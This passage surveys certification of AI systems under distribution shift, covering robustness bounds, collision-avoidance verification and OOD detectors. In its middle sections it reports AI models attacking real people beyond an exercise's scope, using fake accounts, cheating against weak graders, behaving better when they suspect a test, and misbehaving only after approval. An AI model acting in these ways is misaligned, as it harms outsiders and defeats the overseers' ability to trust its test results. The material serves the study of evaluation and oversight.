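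Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, measured how such scores change when pictures are corrupted. They used the same σ and picture size as in the example and averaged the certified radius over all test pictures, counting wrong answers as zero. The average was 0.600 on clean ImageNet pictures and 0.256 on corrupted ones. Among the corrupted pictures, it was 0.385 for corruptions that affect fine detail, such as noise and pixelation, but 0.155 for brightness, contrast, fog, frost and snow.

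Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the training noise. Most of the energy in a natural picture is in broad patches of light and dark, whereas Gaussian noise has equal energy at every scale. The noise therefore disturbs fine detail most, relative to the picture, and the classifier learns to tolerate changes in fine detail better than fog. Classifiers trained for robustness without certificates stayed accurate on the weather pictures, so those pictures were not simply too hard.

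The proposed remedy, FourierMix, varies the training pictures at every scale and rewards consistent answers. It raised the average to 0.397 on corrupted pictures and to 0.239 on the weather group. Most of the gain came from the reward for consistency, since adding a similar reward to ordinary noise training gave 0.395 and 0.220. The improved weather average was still less than a third of the 0.750 the same classifier reached on clean pictures.

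### Certificates for a limited amount of shift

Other certificates cover a whole distribution of inputs that moves by a limited amount. The total variation bound treats a web page that never occurred in testing as entirely new, however much it resembles a tested page. The *Wasserstein distance* takes resemblance into account, because it measures how far the old inputs have to move, on average, to turn the old mix into the new one. With this measure, Gokavarapu and colleagues prove that

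average loss in use ≤ average loss in testing + ρL

where the loss for each case lies between 0 and 1, ρ is an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance, and L is the most that the loss can change per unit of distance. If the tested loss is 0.01, ρ is 0.02 and L is 2, the loss in use is at most 0.05. If L is 100, the bound is 2.01, which is useless because the loss can never exceed 1.

L becomes extremely large for deep networks, according to Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*. They avoid it by smoothing with random changes of colour or brightness instead of separate noise on every pixel. For colour shifts, accuracy then falls by at most

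erf(ε / (2√2 σ))

where ε limits the average size of the shift, σ is the amount of random colour change and erf is a standard function that rises from 0 to 1. If ε is a tenth of σ, accuracy falls by at most 4 percentage points. If ε is half of σ, the limit is about 20 points. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a version that randomly picks one colour channel had a certified accuracy of 87.1% for colour shifts of any size.

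Under this kind of measure, a slightly brighter photograph is only a short distance from the original, because brightness is one of the quantities the measure uses. But the developer has to choose those quantities in advance, and a formula for fog is much harder to write than one for brightness. Kumar and colleagues leave weather, facial expressions and users' preferences to future work.

*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) gives a bound that requires no access to the model's internals, which would suit a company that rents its model from another firm. The bound uses the *Hellinger distance*, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no cases in common. Like total variation, it does not account for how similar a new page is to an old one.

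Conformal prediction can also remain valid under a shift of limited size. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) assumes that the shift changes no value by more than η, and it adds η to the cut-off. If the booking agent's cost estimates have a cut-off of $40 and the shift changes their errors by at most $15, the new cut-off is $55.

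The weak point of all these certificates is the number that limits the shift. A developer can estimate it from samples of the new conditions once the agent is deployed, but before then has to forecast it. The bounds of Gokavarapu and colleagues and of Kumar and colleagues also assume that the right answer for each input stays the same. Gokavarapu and colleagues explain that without this assumption the bound needs a further term, which nobody can work out from unlabelled data. Like reweighting, these bounds do not protect against concept shift, because ρ can be zero while the agent's answers become wrong.

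### What the collision-avoidance proofs cover

ACAS X is a family of systems that advise aircraft on avoiding mid-air collisions. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises turns. Its early design stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. That size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers compressed the table into 45 small neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. The system chooses a network based on its previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are at the same height. That network uses the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, along with both aircraft's speeds, to score five options, including a strong left turn and "clear of conflict".

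*Reluplex* (2017) presented a method for proving properties of these networks. Each network has 300 units that output either their input or zero, so its formula depends on which units are on. The program searches for an input that breaks the property and splits the problem into cases only when it has to. If it rules out every case, the property holds. For 42 of the networks, the program proved that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in specified encounters with an intruder directly ahead. For one network, it proved that a nearby intruder approaching from the left always leads to a strong right turn. Another property was false, and the program ran out of time on a further one. Because the program used rounded arithmetic, even its successful proofs depend on the small assumption that rounding errors did not affect the result.

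Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such properties "only sanity checks". Whether two aircraft collide also depends on how quickly the pilot obeys, how the aircraft responds, what the other aircraft does and what advice follows a second later. A proof about the whole loop needs a mathematical model of these factors. Their method uses the model to calculate, second by second, every position the aircraft could reach. If none is a near-collision, the real system is safe as long as the real aircraft stay within the model's limits. Their examples were simplified systems inspired by ACAS X, and the one that advised turns kept both aircraft at fixed speeds.

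*A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) shows how much depends on those limits. It studies a simplified system that tells a pilot to climb or descend while the other aircraft flies level. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined the 45-network design itself. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with advisories and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed, then worked backwards from every possible near-collision to check whether any encounter could lead to one. The table gives the results of both studies.

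| System | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Climb and descend | Pilot obeys at once, accelerating at a quarter to a third of g | Safe |
| Climb and descend | Pilot may accelerate at up to half of g | No guarantee |
| Climb and descend | Pilot may react up to three seconds late | No guarantee |
| Climb and descend | Same delay, but the system may reverse its advice only once | Safe |
| ACAS Xu prototype | Own speed anywhere from 100 to 1,200 feet per second | Near-collisions |
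| ACAS Xu prototype | Own speed from 950 to 1,000 feet per second | Near-collision at 964.1 |
| ACAS Xu prototype, inputs rounded | Own speed from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second | Safe |

The first four rows use the same neural networks. A pilot who responds late breaks the guarantee because the aircraft may climb for three seconds after the system orders a descent. By then the aircraft may be above the intruder, so the system switches to "climb" just as the pilot starts to obey the earlier order. This cycle can repeat until the aircraft meet.

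Bak and Tran found their first near-collisions in under a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back toward that path. The analysis assumed perfect sensors and pilots, so neither was at fault. The properties proved for individual networks were true, but they did not guarantee that the system as a whole was safe.

The proof attempt also found failures that random testing would usually miss. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters in which the aircraft started at different heights. The batches averaged 0.07 near-collisions each, so at least 93 of the 100 had none. A developer who ran one batch would probably have concluded that the system was safe in such encounters.

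These results come from an early research prototype and are not evidence about the version of ACAS X that aircraft use today. They are relevant, though, to the debate about whether an ODD has a sharp boundary. A human expert is unlikely to have picked 1,000 feet per second as the lowest safe speed, but verification found a boundary near that speed. Ryan and McDermid called for this sort of probing without knowing whether it was feasible. It was feasible here because a few numbers describe the whole encounter.

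The European aviation regulator, EASA, wants one list of operating conditions for the whole system and a more detailed one, which it calls the ODD, for the part that contains machine learning. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), from the German Aerospace Center, sets out a procedure for deriving the second list from the first and applies it to PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system with neural networks. The ODD has to give the range of each quantity and how often its values occur, so that developers can check whether the training data match. The developers also describe scenarios outside the intended conditions and what the system does in them. Werner and colleagues state that the procedure meets only some of EASA's objectives and cannot by itself make a full safety argument.

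Ranges are the easier part. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), Christensen, Köster and colleagues point out that experts can rarely say in advance how the quantities constrain one another, for example how a safe landing speed depends on wind and visibility. They build the ODD from recorded flights or other data instead. Each recorded condition lends nearby conditions a score between 0 and 1, and the scores combine as

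α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × …

A condition that gets 0.6 from one record and 0.5 from another scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. It belongs to the operational design domain (ODD) if its score reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues set this threshold by conformal calibration so that the ODD wrongly excludes only a chosen share of familiar conditions. That share is reliable only if the data are exchangeable. Membership also shows only that a condition resembles recorded ones, not that the system is safe in it. The prototype's near-collisions happened well inside its intended range of speeds.

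### General agents and their models of the world

No one can write a few equations that describe everything a general agent may meet. Taking a different theoretical approach, Richens and Everitt proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024) that an agent whose decisions stay near-optimal under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

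Suppose strikes both raise fares and cause cancellations, and a booking agent has noticed that high fares often precede cancellations. If fares rise for a holiday instead, an agent that relies on this correlation will buy expensive refundable tickets unnecessarily. To decide well in both situations, it has to distinguish what causes cancellations from what is only correlated with them. In the proof, an experimenter reconstructs the agent's model from its choices by varying the conditions until the agent prefers a different action. The probabilities it acts on can be worked out from the point where it switches.

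For a certifier, the theorem is more useful for refusing a certificate than for granting one. An agent with a badly wrong causal model cannot be robust to all the shifts in the set, so one clear causal mistake is evidence against a claim of broad robustness. To grant a certificate using the theorem, the certifier would first have to show that the agent is robust to all those shifts, which is what the certificate was supposed to establish. An accurate causal model also does not guarantee the right goal, since an agent can understand airline prices perfectly and still favour expensive flights.

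Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that certifiers should give up on uniform guarantees for general agents. They prove that if an agent's fixed rule for choosing actions is less than optimal, then for any given proportion, there is a long enough goal on which the agent falls short of the best possible success rate by that proportion. For example, an agent that achieves 99% of the best possible success rate on one task achieves less than 1% of the best possible rate on a goal that requires 500 such successes in a row.

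One proposal is to certify single *transitions*, that is, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Suppose that pressing "confirm" completes a booking 83% of the time. The auditor asks the agent to choose between two goals: completing exactly r bookings in nine attempts, or exactly r + 1. The auditor repeats this with r increasing from zero. An agent that knows the true rate should switch from the higher number to the lower at r = 8, the first value for which (r + 1)/10 exceeds 0.83. The auditor then estimates the agent's belief as (8 + 0.5)/10, or 85%.

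With n attempts, and an agent whose success rate on these goals is at most a fraction δ below the best possible, the estimate P̂ differs from the true probability P by at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

For a perfect agent, the limit is 5 percentage points with nine attempts and 0.5 points with 99 attempts. If δ is 10%, the limit is about 8 points with nine attempts.

This suggests a certificate that lists the steps an agent understands. Lu and colleagues observe that success on a website often depends on one step, such as logging in or submitting a payment form, so an auditor could concentrate on those. Conditions can still change after the certificate is issued. The procedure compares the agent's belief with the true probability, which the auditor must already know. If a redesigned page cuts the success rate to 50%, the agent may go on acting as if it were 85%. The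 theory also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible steps such as giving up a refund.

### Whether stated assumptions are worth having

Supporters of formal methods can reply that an operator can monitor a stated assumption, whereas a test score, such as a 98% pass rate, comes with no list of the conditions it depends on. Operators can monitor the assumptions in the collision-avoidance proofs. An aircraft measures its own speed, so its operator knows that a proof for 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second does not apply at 964. Flight records would also show whether pilots respond within three seconds.

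The reply is convincing where a few measurable quantities describe the conditions. It works less well for randomized smoothing, because a camera in fog captures only the foggy picture, and the operator has no clear version to measure the distance from. For an agent that reads web pages, there is no agreed measure of distance.

The assumption that the right answers stay the same is even harder to monitor. In the concept-shift simulation by Priye and colleagues, the monitor detected a shift of 2.5% severity within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

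## When a model can tell a test from real use

Testers always leave some conditions uncovered, usually hoping they will be rare. But one uncovered condition is present in every deployment, which is that the agent is no longer being tested. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is probably testing it. If an agent can recognize tests and acts differently in them, its test results describe behavior that customers may never see.

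Suppose that the booking agent's test requests all come from travellers with made-up names and lead to copies of airline websites where no payment goes through. Real requests have neither feature. Let f_T be the agent's failure rate in situations that look to it like a test, and f_R its failure rate in situations that look real. If a share s of the test cases and a share u of the cases in use look like tests, then

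failure rate in testing = s × f_T + (1 − s) × f_R

failure rate in use = u × f_T + (1 − u) × f_R

Here s is 1 and u is 0, so testers measure only f_T and customers experience only f_R. Testers can say with 95% confidence that f_T is at most 1% after 300 cases without a failure, and at most 0.01% after 30,000. With either number of cases, f_R could be anything from 0 to 100%.

This is a covariate shift, since the right response to each request stays the same. It is the largest one possible because the total variation distance between testing and use is 1. The total variation bound therefore permits any failure rate, and there are no real-looking test cases to reweight. The theorem of Shakhovska and colleagues about a feature that is always zero under test conditions also applies, with "looks real" as the feature. Testers who worry about cancelled flights can stage some, but staging a case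 that looks real is harder because the model may detect the staging.

A few convincing cases among many obvious ones provide little evidence about f_R. If 15 of the 300 cases look real to the model and it handles all 15 correctly, the 95% upper confidence limit on f_R is still 18%. The testers can calculate that limit only if they know which 15 cases the model took for real.

### Two suspicions with opposite effects

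Recognizing a test makes the results misleading only if it changes what the model does. If the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use (f_T = f_R), test results carry over even if it remarks on the test in every run, a property that cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) calls *evaluation invariance*. A model may behave better because it suspects that someone is checking its conduct, which makes it look better in tests than it would be in use. It may also act more freely because it thinks the people and systems around it are fake, which makes it look worse.

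Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, count the two suspicions separately in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They call the belief that the surroundings are fake *simulation awareness*. One run can contain both suspicions, and their effects could cancel out in an average, making the model's behaviour look invariant.

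An experiment therefore has to vary two cues independently. Using one task, researchers can randomly add or omit a sign that someone is examining the model's conduct, and separately randomize whether the surroundings look real or simulated. If harmful actions become rarer when the sign of examination is present, the model behaves better under examination. If they become more common when the surroundings look fake, the model acts more freely in settings it takes to be simulated. If neither cue changes the rate of harmful actions, recognizing a test probably makes no difference, as long as the model's written reasoning shows that it noticed the cues.

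*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on whether telling a model it is being tested changes its behaviour. Two Claude models attempted a task with a tempting shortcut, with or without an opening line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of runs, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, it shows how a developer could mistake a model's recognition of a test for honesty. Fable 5.2 cheated far less than other models on most of the tasks peralice designed to tempt models into cheating, but it also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a weak grader.

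Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported an effect in the same direction from directly changing a model's awareness of being tested. Removing this awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common, and injecting it made that behaviour rarer.

When Anthropic reran the Claude Mythos 5 incident, signs that the internet was real or simulated changed what the model wrote but had no clear effect on what it did.

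How often a model recognizes tests is therefore a poor measure of how much that recognition changes its actions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, as cheema quotes it, reports that test awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript, so the figure doesn't depend on the model mentioning a test. But cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of whether those choices became safer or more harmful, or by how much.

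### Anthropic's replication of its own incidents

After its models broke into real systems during security tests, Anthropic simulated those situations and ran newer models in them. One simulation was a misconfigured hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to do so in roughly 30%.

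Whenever the two newer models acted harmfully, they had first stated that their environment was simulated. They were right, which makes the 30% hard to interpret. They might have held back on a real network, in which case the replication overstates the danger. Or they might have described a real network as simulated too and carried on, as Mythos 5 did in the original incident. Every run was simulated, so the result fits both explanations. Varying how real the environment looks to the newer models, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5, would help to distinguish them.

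### The AISI incident and two readings of its replays

A separate incident in AISI's own testing led to a public disagreement about the newer models. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately switched on internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

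AISI and Anthropic each replayed the transcript and published their findings on 23 October. On long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its history with a summary, a step called *compaction*. Järviniemi and colleagues took a summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated all replies.

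With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. Doubt about whether the maintainer was real therefore cannot fully explain the attacks. The model's arguments for that doubt were also poor. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, but a human who used such assistants would have one too.

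Of the seven models in these replays, all but Claude Opus 5.5 frequently attacked under conditions where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, this gap between answers and behavior was clear in just three models. A model can also recognize an interview as a test, and good answers in one are weak evidence of how it will behave during a long task. Answers can also depend on who the model expects to read them. In its work on the earlier incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise.

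AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises that resembled the incident. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason given in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
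| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Of the two zeros, GPT-5.5's deserves less trust. It mostly held back because it met or expected obstacles, such as a blocked sign-up page, so it might attack where the obstacles are smaller. The rates also depend heavily on the exercise. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had rates of 1% or less here but took severe action in roughly 30% of runs in Anthropic's replication, which used different scenarios and counted different acts.

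Both organizations found that the newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5. Brinsa's *Safe, as They See It* (2026) puts the rate in Anthropic's replays at 0% to 13% for the newer models and 83% for Mythos 5. According to Brinsa, Anthropic doubts that awareness of the test explains the difference. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) also describes a disagreement over whether the improvement came from better training or awareness of the test.

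Järviniemi and colleagues write that they cannot confidently attribute the lower rates to better alignment. In the 100 exercises, Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When asked afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, it identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers. The newer Claude models were much more suspicious. From reading transcripts, the researchers also think suspicion may partly explain why Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays.

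Some evidence supports Anthropic's reading. In its September assessment, adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning, and the newer models mostly gave the right reasons for holding back. But the biased-reasoning scores also came from tests, and a model that suspects it is being tested may write the reasons an examiner would want. The newer models differ from Mythos 5 in both training and awareness, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. AISI's caution is the safer basis for a certificate. AISI's low rates are estimates of f_T, and an auditor applying them to real use has to show that suspicion of being tested did not produce them.

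AISI does not discount bad results in the same way. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat harmful conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning includes a claim that the setting is simulated. They advise this because Mythos 5 made the same claim while it was attacking a real person.

### When a model misjudges what the test is for

Evaluation awareness can also lower a score. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in real use. The tests were long tasks in which the agent came across a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond. The researchers compared these with decisions from real use that depended on a similar distinction.

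All six models succeeded less often in the tests than in production. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring. To find out whether such ideas affect behaviour, the researchers varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and telling them an incorrect one lowered it substantially.

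SEIKOURI's commentary *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* reports that GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when told that a test checked whether it respected warnings, but 18% of the time when told that the same test checked resistance to prompt injection.

A model could have a sensible reason for changing its behaviour so much. Suppose the booking agent reaches a page with the notice "Ask the account holder before accepting this voucher". If the agent thinks the test concerns warnings, it stops and asks. If it thinks the test concerns prompt injection, the notice looks like an instruction planted by an attacker, and ignoring it looks correct. Hsu and Arnesen's results fit this explanation but do not establish it.

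The experiment also shows that f_T varies with which test the model thinks it is taking. An experimenter who varied only the sentence "this is an evaluation" would have concluded that recognizing the test made no difference. In peralice's experiment, the added line described what the benchmark measured, so Fable 5.2 may have responded more to the stated purpose than to being in a test.

As models get better at guessing what testers want, their safety scores could rise without any improvement in real use. Tests that once understated a model's safety, an error a developer might welcome as cautious, could then become accurate or even overstate it.

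### Making tests resemble real use

Developers can try to remove the differences that a model might notice. For its 100 exercises, AISI used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole environment. Full simulation protects real people, but the simulating models invent every reply from a website or server. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes an earlier use of the exercises, before that model's release.

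Järviniemi and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for each of the other six models. Most of the models considered whether services such as GitHub were simulated, but all except GPT-6 Astra stated more often that they were real. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its replays of the July incident because the model's simulation awareness was too high for reliable conclusions. The model's 32% attack rate in the exercises is hard to interpret for the same reason, although the attacks broke the rules whether or not the targets were real.

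*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a second approach, in which OpenAI's researchers take conversations from a recent deployment, remove identifying details, and simulate how a new model would behave given the same openings. Real openings should contain fewer signs of a test than invented ones. They also occur in roughly the same proportions as in customer use, which helps with ordinary covariate shift. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 includes forecasts of misaligned behaviour made this way for ChatGPT and for the company's internal use.

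Replaying past traffic works better for conversations than for long agent tasks. If the old booking agent didn't press the voucher button and the new one does, the record contains no page to show next, so someone has to invent one. The more the new agent's actions differ from the old one's, the more of its environment is artificial. Past traffic also reflects what customers asked of the previous model, and a more capable model may get different requests.

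Counting how often a model mentions a test is an incomplete measure of realism, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Hsu and Arnesen used a more direct measure, comparing success rates in tests and in production, and found that the tests they studied were unrepresentative for all six models. OpenAI has started to track this gap, but a developer can compute it only once a model is in use, which is too late for the first release decision. SEIKOURI reports that OpenAI sees more evaluation awareness in each new generation of its models, so a newer model may recognize a test that an older one did not.

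### What no test before approval can exclude

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss behaviour that begins only after approval. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) considers an adversary that interferes with a system only after it has been certified. Singh compares this to the software that let some cars meet emissions limits during official tests but exceed them on the road.

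Before approval, the evaluator sees exactly what an untouched system would have produced, so no analysis of the results can reveal the adversary. Suppose that the certificate allows H further cases without inspection, that the failure rate is p without interference and v with it, and that an untouched system has at least a probability 1 − γ of getting the certificate. For any evaluator who meets these conditions, some adversary can cause an average of at least

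H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

extra failures. With 1,000 bookings, failure rates of 1% and 20%, and a 95% chance of approval, that is about 180 extra failures. The number of test cases does not appear in the formula. A longer or stricter test helps only by making untouched systems less likely to pass.

The adversary can also be an attacker who controls what the agent's tools return. In one of Singh's experiments, a banking agent built on GPT-4.1-mini received planted instructions only after certification, which caused an estimated 1.98 extra security violations per four tasks.

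A model may be able to infer that it has been approved even when the moment of approval is hidden. Singh gave a language model the role of attacker and let it see only unreliable clues about whether the assessment was still running. Its estimate of the probability that certification had already happened averaged 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards. With clues chosen at random, the figures were 14% and 49%.

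Singh gave that model a hostile objective, so the experiment is not evidence that ordinary models wait for approval before misbehaving. The theorem concerns what a clean test record can rule out, and it assumes that the certificate is permanent and that no one inspects later cases. When Singh's evaluator kept watching and could revoke the certificate, an attacker who could see the monitor's rule committed 3.81 violations per 24 assigned tasks, down from 12.00. One drawback was that the agent carried out fewer tasks.

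## Detecting unfamiliar inputs

No set of tests covers everything an agent will meet, but an operator can check each input while the agent works. A detector for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs scores the input, compares the score with a threshold, and accepts or flags the input. With such a detector, the booking agent might have stopped at the voucher page because the page scored as unlike the airline pages in its tests.

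### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Developers usually have to choose the threshold using familiar data alone. If a higher score means a more familiar input, a developer can score 1,000 familiar inputs not used in training and set the threshold to flag the lowest 50. About 5% of later familiar inputs will then trigger a false alarm, as long as they come from the same source. The threshold alone doesn't determine what share of unfamiliar inputs the detector catches, because that also depends on which ones turn up.

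To estimate that share, researchers test detectors on inputs they have chosen as unfamiliar. One of the two measures they usually report is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector scores a random unfamiliar input as less familiar than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The other measure, *FPR95*, is an error rate at one threshold, and papers define it in two ways. Some report the share of familiar inputs that trigger false alarms when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. Others report the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass as familiar when the detector accepts 95% of familiar ones. All the miss rates below use the second definition, which gives the miss rate at 5% false alarms.

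### Scores based on the model's answer

A classifier gives each class c a raw score, or *logit*, ℓ_c, and turns the logits into probabilities:

p_c = e^(ℓ_c) / Σ e^(ℓ_k), summed over all classes k

The simplest detector uses the highest of these probabilities as its score, on the theory that a model is less sure of its answer when the input is unfamiliar. But a model can also be unsure about familiar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) looked at ImageNet photographs that contain several objects and so have more than one correct label. Scores based on the model's answer separated these familiar photographs from photographs of new categories with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Models were also as sure of their answers on pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as on familiar pictures.

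The *energy score* uses the logits before the conversion to probabilities:

s(x) = log Σ e^(ℓ_c)

An input with logits 10, 5 and 5 and another with logits 5, 0 and 0 both give the first class a probability of 98.7%, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Their energy scores are about 10 and 5, so this detector can register that the second input matches every class less well. It typically fails because it doesn't register whether any one class stands out. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, tested it on CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a written label. In that test, the energy score was almost the same as the average match across all labels. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the familiar data, the detector missed 97% of unfamiliar pictures.

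A model's confidence can even rise as inputs become stranger. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks of ReLU units, which output either their input or zero. The argument runs as follows:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of convex regions. Within each region, the logits are a linear function of the input, f(x) = Vx + a.
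2. Multiply an input x by an ever larger number α. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, αx eventually enters one region and stays there.
3. The logits are then αVx + a. As long as no two rows of V are identical, for almost every x one class pulls ahead of the others in proportion to α, and its probability approaches 1.

If one of two classes gains a lead of 0.1 for each unit of α, its probability is about 73% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 100. Rescaling the probabilities afterwards cannot prevent this increase.

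The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so it does not apply directly to photographs, and the attention layers in language models fall outside its assumptions. Hein and colleagues also showed that a different design, a network based on distances to its training examples, spreads its confidence almost evenly across classes far from those examples. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class of a particular form rules out arbitrarily high confidence. Far from the data, a ReLU network with this addition predicts the extra class. These guarantees are of little use for the voucher page, which differs from an ordinary booking page by one button.

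### Distance, disagreement and density

Instead of the answer, a detector can examine the *features*, the list of numbers that a network computes just before its logits. The *Mahalanobis distance* compares the features φ(x) with the average features μ_c of each class, and the detector takes the smallest result:

d(x) = min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Σ describes how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and an unrelated one has a standard deviation of 10, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the distance for the first feature but only 0.25 for the second.

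The formula treats every class as a bell-shaped cloud of the same shape. Müller and Hein (2025) found that many networks violate this assumption, mainly because the overall size of the features varies too much. An input with small features then gets a small distance whether it is familiar or not, so plain black pictures can pass as familiar. *Mahalanobis++*, the method they propose, divides each list of features by its overall size before measuring the distance. For one network, SwinV2-B, this cut the miss rate on a set of new object categories from 58.2% to 31.3%.

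A *nearest-neighbour* detector scores a new input by its distance to the closest stored familiar example, or to the kth closest. It doesn't assume that familiar examples form bell-shaped clouds. Its weakness is that almost any input has a near neighbour in a large, varied reference set. De la Jara and colleagues used CLIP's features to compare new pictures with 25,000 ImageNet photographs. A threshold that accepted 95% of held-out ImageNet photographs also accepted between 93.7% and 99.3% of the pictures in each of four collections traditionally used as unfamiliar inputs. This is partly a fault of the collections, one of which contained a copy of an ImageNet photograph.

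Another approach is to train several models and measure how much they disagree. With H for entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, the disagreement is

H(average of the models' probabilities) − average of H(each model's probabilities)

The disagreement measure is about 0.92 bits if two models are each 99% sure of different answers, and 0 if both are undecided between the same two answers. It therefore separates inputs the models disagree about from inputs that are simply ambiguous. But models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues trained an approximate version of such a group of models to recognize aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and found that it became worse at detecting other objects as the training data grew. More data made the plausible models more alike, which removed the disagreement that the detector relies on.

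*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) samples slightly altered versions of one network, instead of training several models, and compares how their answers shift on new and trusted inputs. With CIFAR-10's small photographs as the familiar data, the method's AUROC was 0.939 for pictures very different from CIFAR-10's and 0.852 for similar ones.

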